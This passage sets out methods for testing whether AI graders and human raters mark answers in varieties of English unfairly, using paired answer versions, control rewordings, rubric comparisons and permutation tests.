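Researchers should also vary the quality of the content by writing a good and a weak answer to each request. They would then produce each answer in Standard English, in a Standard English rewording and in the variety. Suppose a grader told to mark only the content gives these average marks out of 10.

| | Standard English | Reworded control | Variety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good content | 8.0 | 7.8 | 7.0 |
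| Weak content | 4.0 | 3.8 | 3.6 |
| Difference | 4.0 | 4.0 | 3.4 |

Compared with the control, the grader takes 0.8 of a mark off a good answer for the variety and 0.2 off a weak one. This shrinks the gap between them from 4.0 marks to 3.4, so the grader is also less able to tell good answers from weak ones. A test with only good answers would miss the smaller gap, which could lead a developer to train a model on the wrong answers.

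The same grader should then mark the answers again with instructions that include the language. If the task is a formal letter in Standard English, answers in the variety should now lose more marks. If they lose about as many as before, the grader was probably marking the language even when its instructions left it out. The models that Jadhav and colleagues tested took marks off essays for non-native phrasing after being told not to. If the user asked for the variety, the answers in Standard English should lose marks instead.

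Marking criteria can favour one variety of English. *Judging the Judges* (2026) reports informal checks on a set of medical questions with marking criteria in English. When the questions were in Spanish, answers in English often got higher marks than answers in Spanish, and translating the criteria into Spanish raised the Spanish answers' marks. The effect may be weaker between varieties of one language, but criteria that list acceptable phrases should include phrases from each variety.

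How the answers are presented to a grader also matters. Kondapally and colleagues found more bias against African American English when models rated tweets side by side, and naming the dialect made the bias worse. Researchers should therefore leave out dialect labels. They should also test judges on both single answers and pairs, because developers use judges both ways.

People who speak the variety should be among the human raters. They can tell whether an answer is unclear or merely unfamiliar to outsiders, and whether a model has imitated the variety badly. The school methods apply to human raters with little change. Because raters remember what they have read, each should see only one version of an answer, as in Johnson and VanBrackle's experiment with exam essays.

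A grader can be unfair even if its average penalty is zero. Debelak (2026), in *FairTree*, adapts a method from school testing to separate two faults in an essay-scoring system: marking non-native writers consistently too low, and marking some of them accurately and others arbitrarily. One version shuffles the writers' group labels 5,000 times and compares the groups' marking errors each time. If the errors differ more between the real groups than between nearly all the shuffled ones, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

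Debelak's method needs a trusted mark for every essay, and human marks may be biased too. If each answer is written in both Standard English and another variety, researchers can use the difference between its two marks instead. Suppose one grader marks four answers one mark lower in the variety, while another changes their marks by −3, +3, −2 and +2. The second grader's average change is zero, but its marks are less reliable than the first grader's. A developer could correct the first grader by adding one mark to every answer in the variety, but no fixed adjustment would correct the second.
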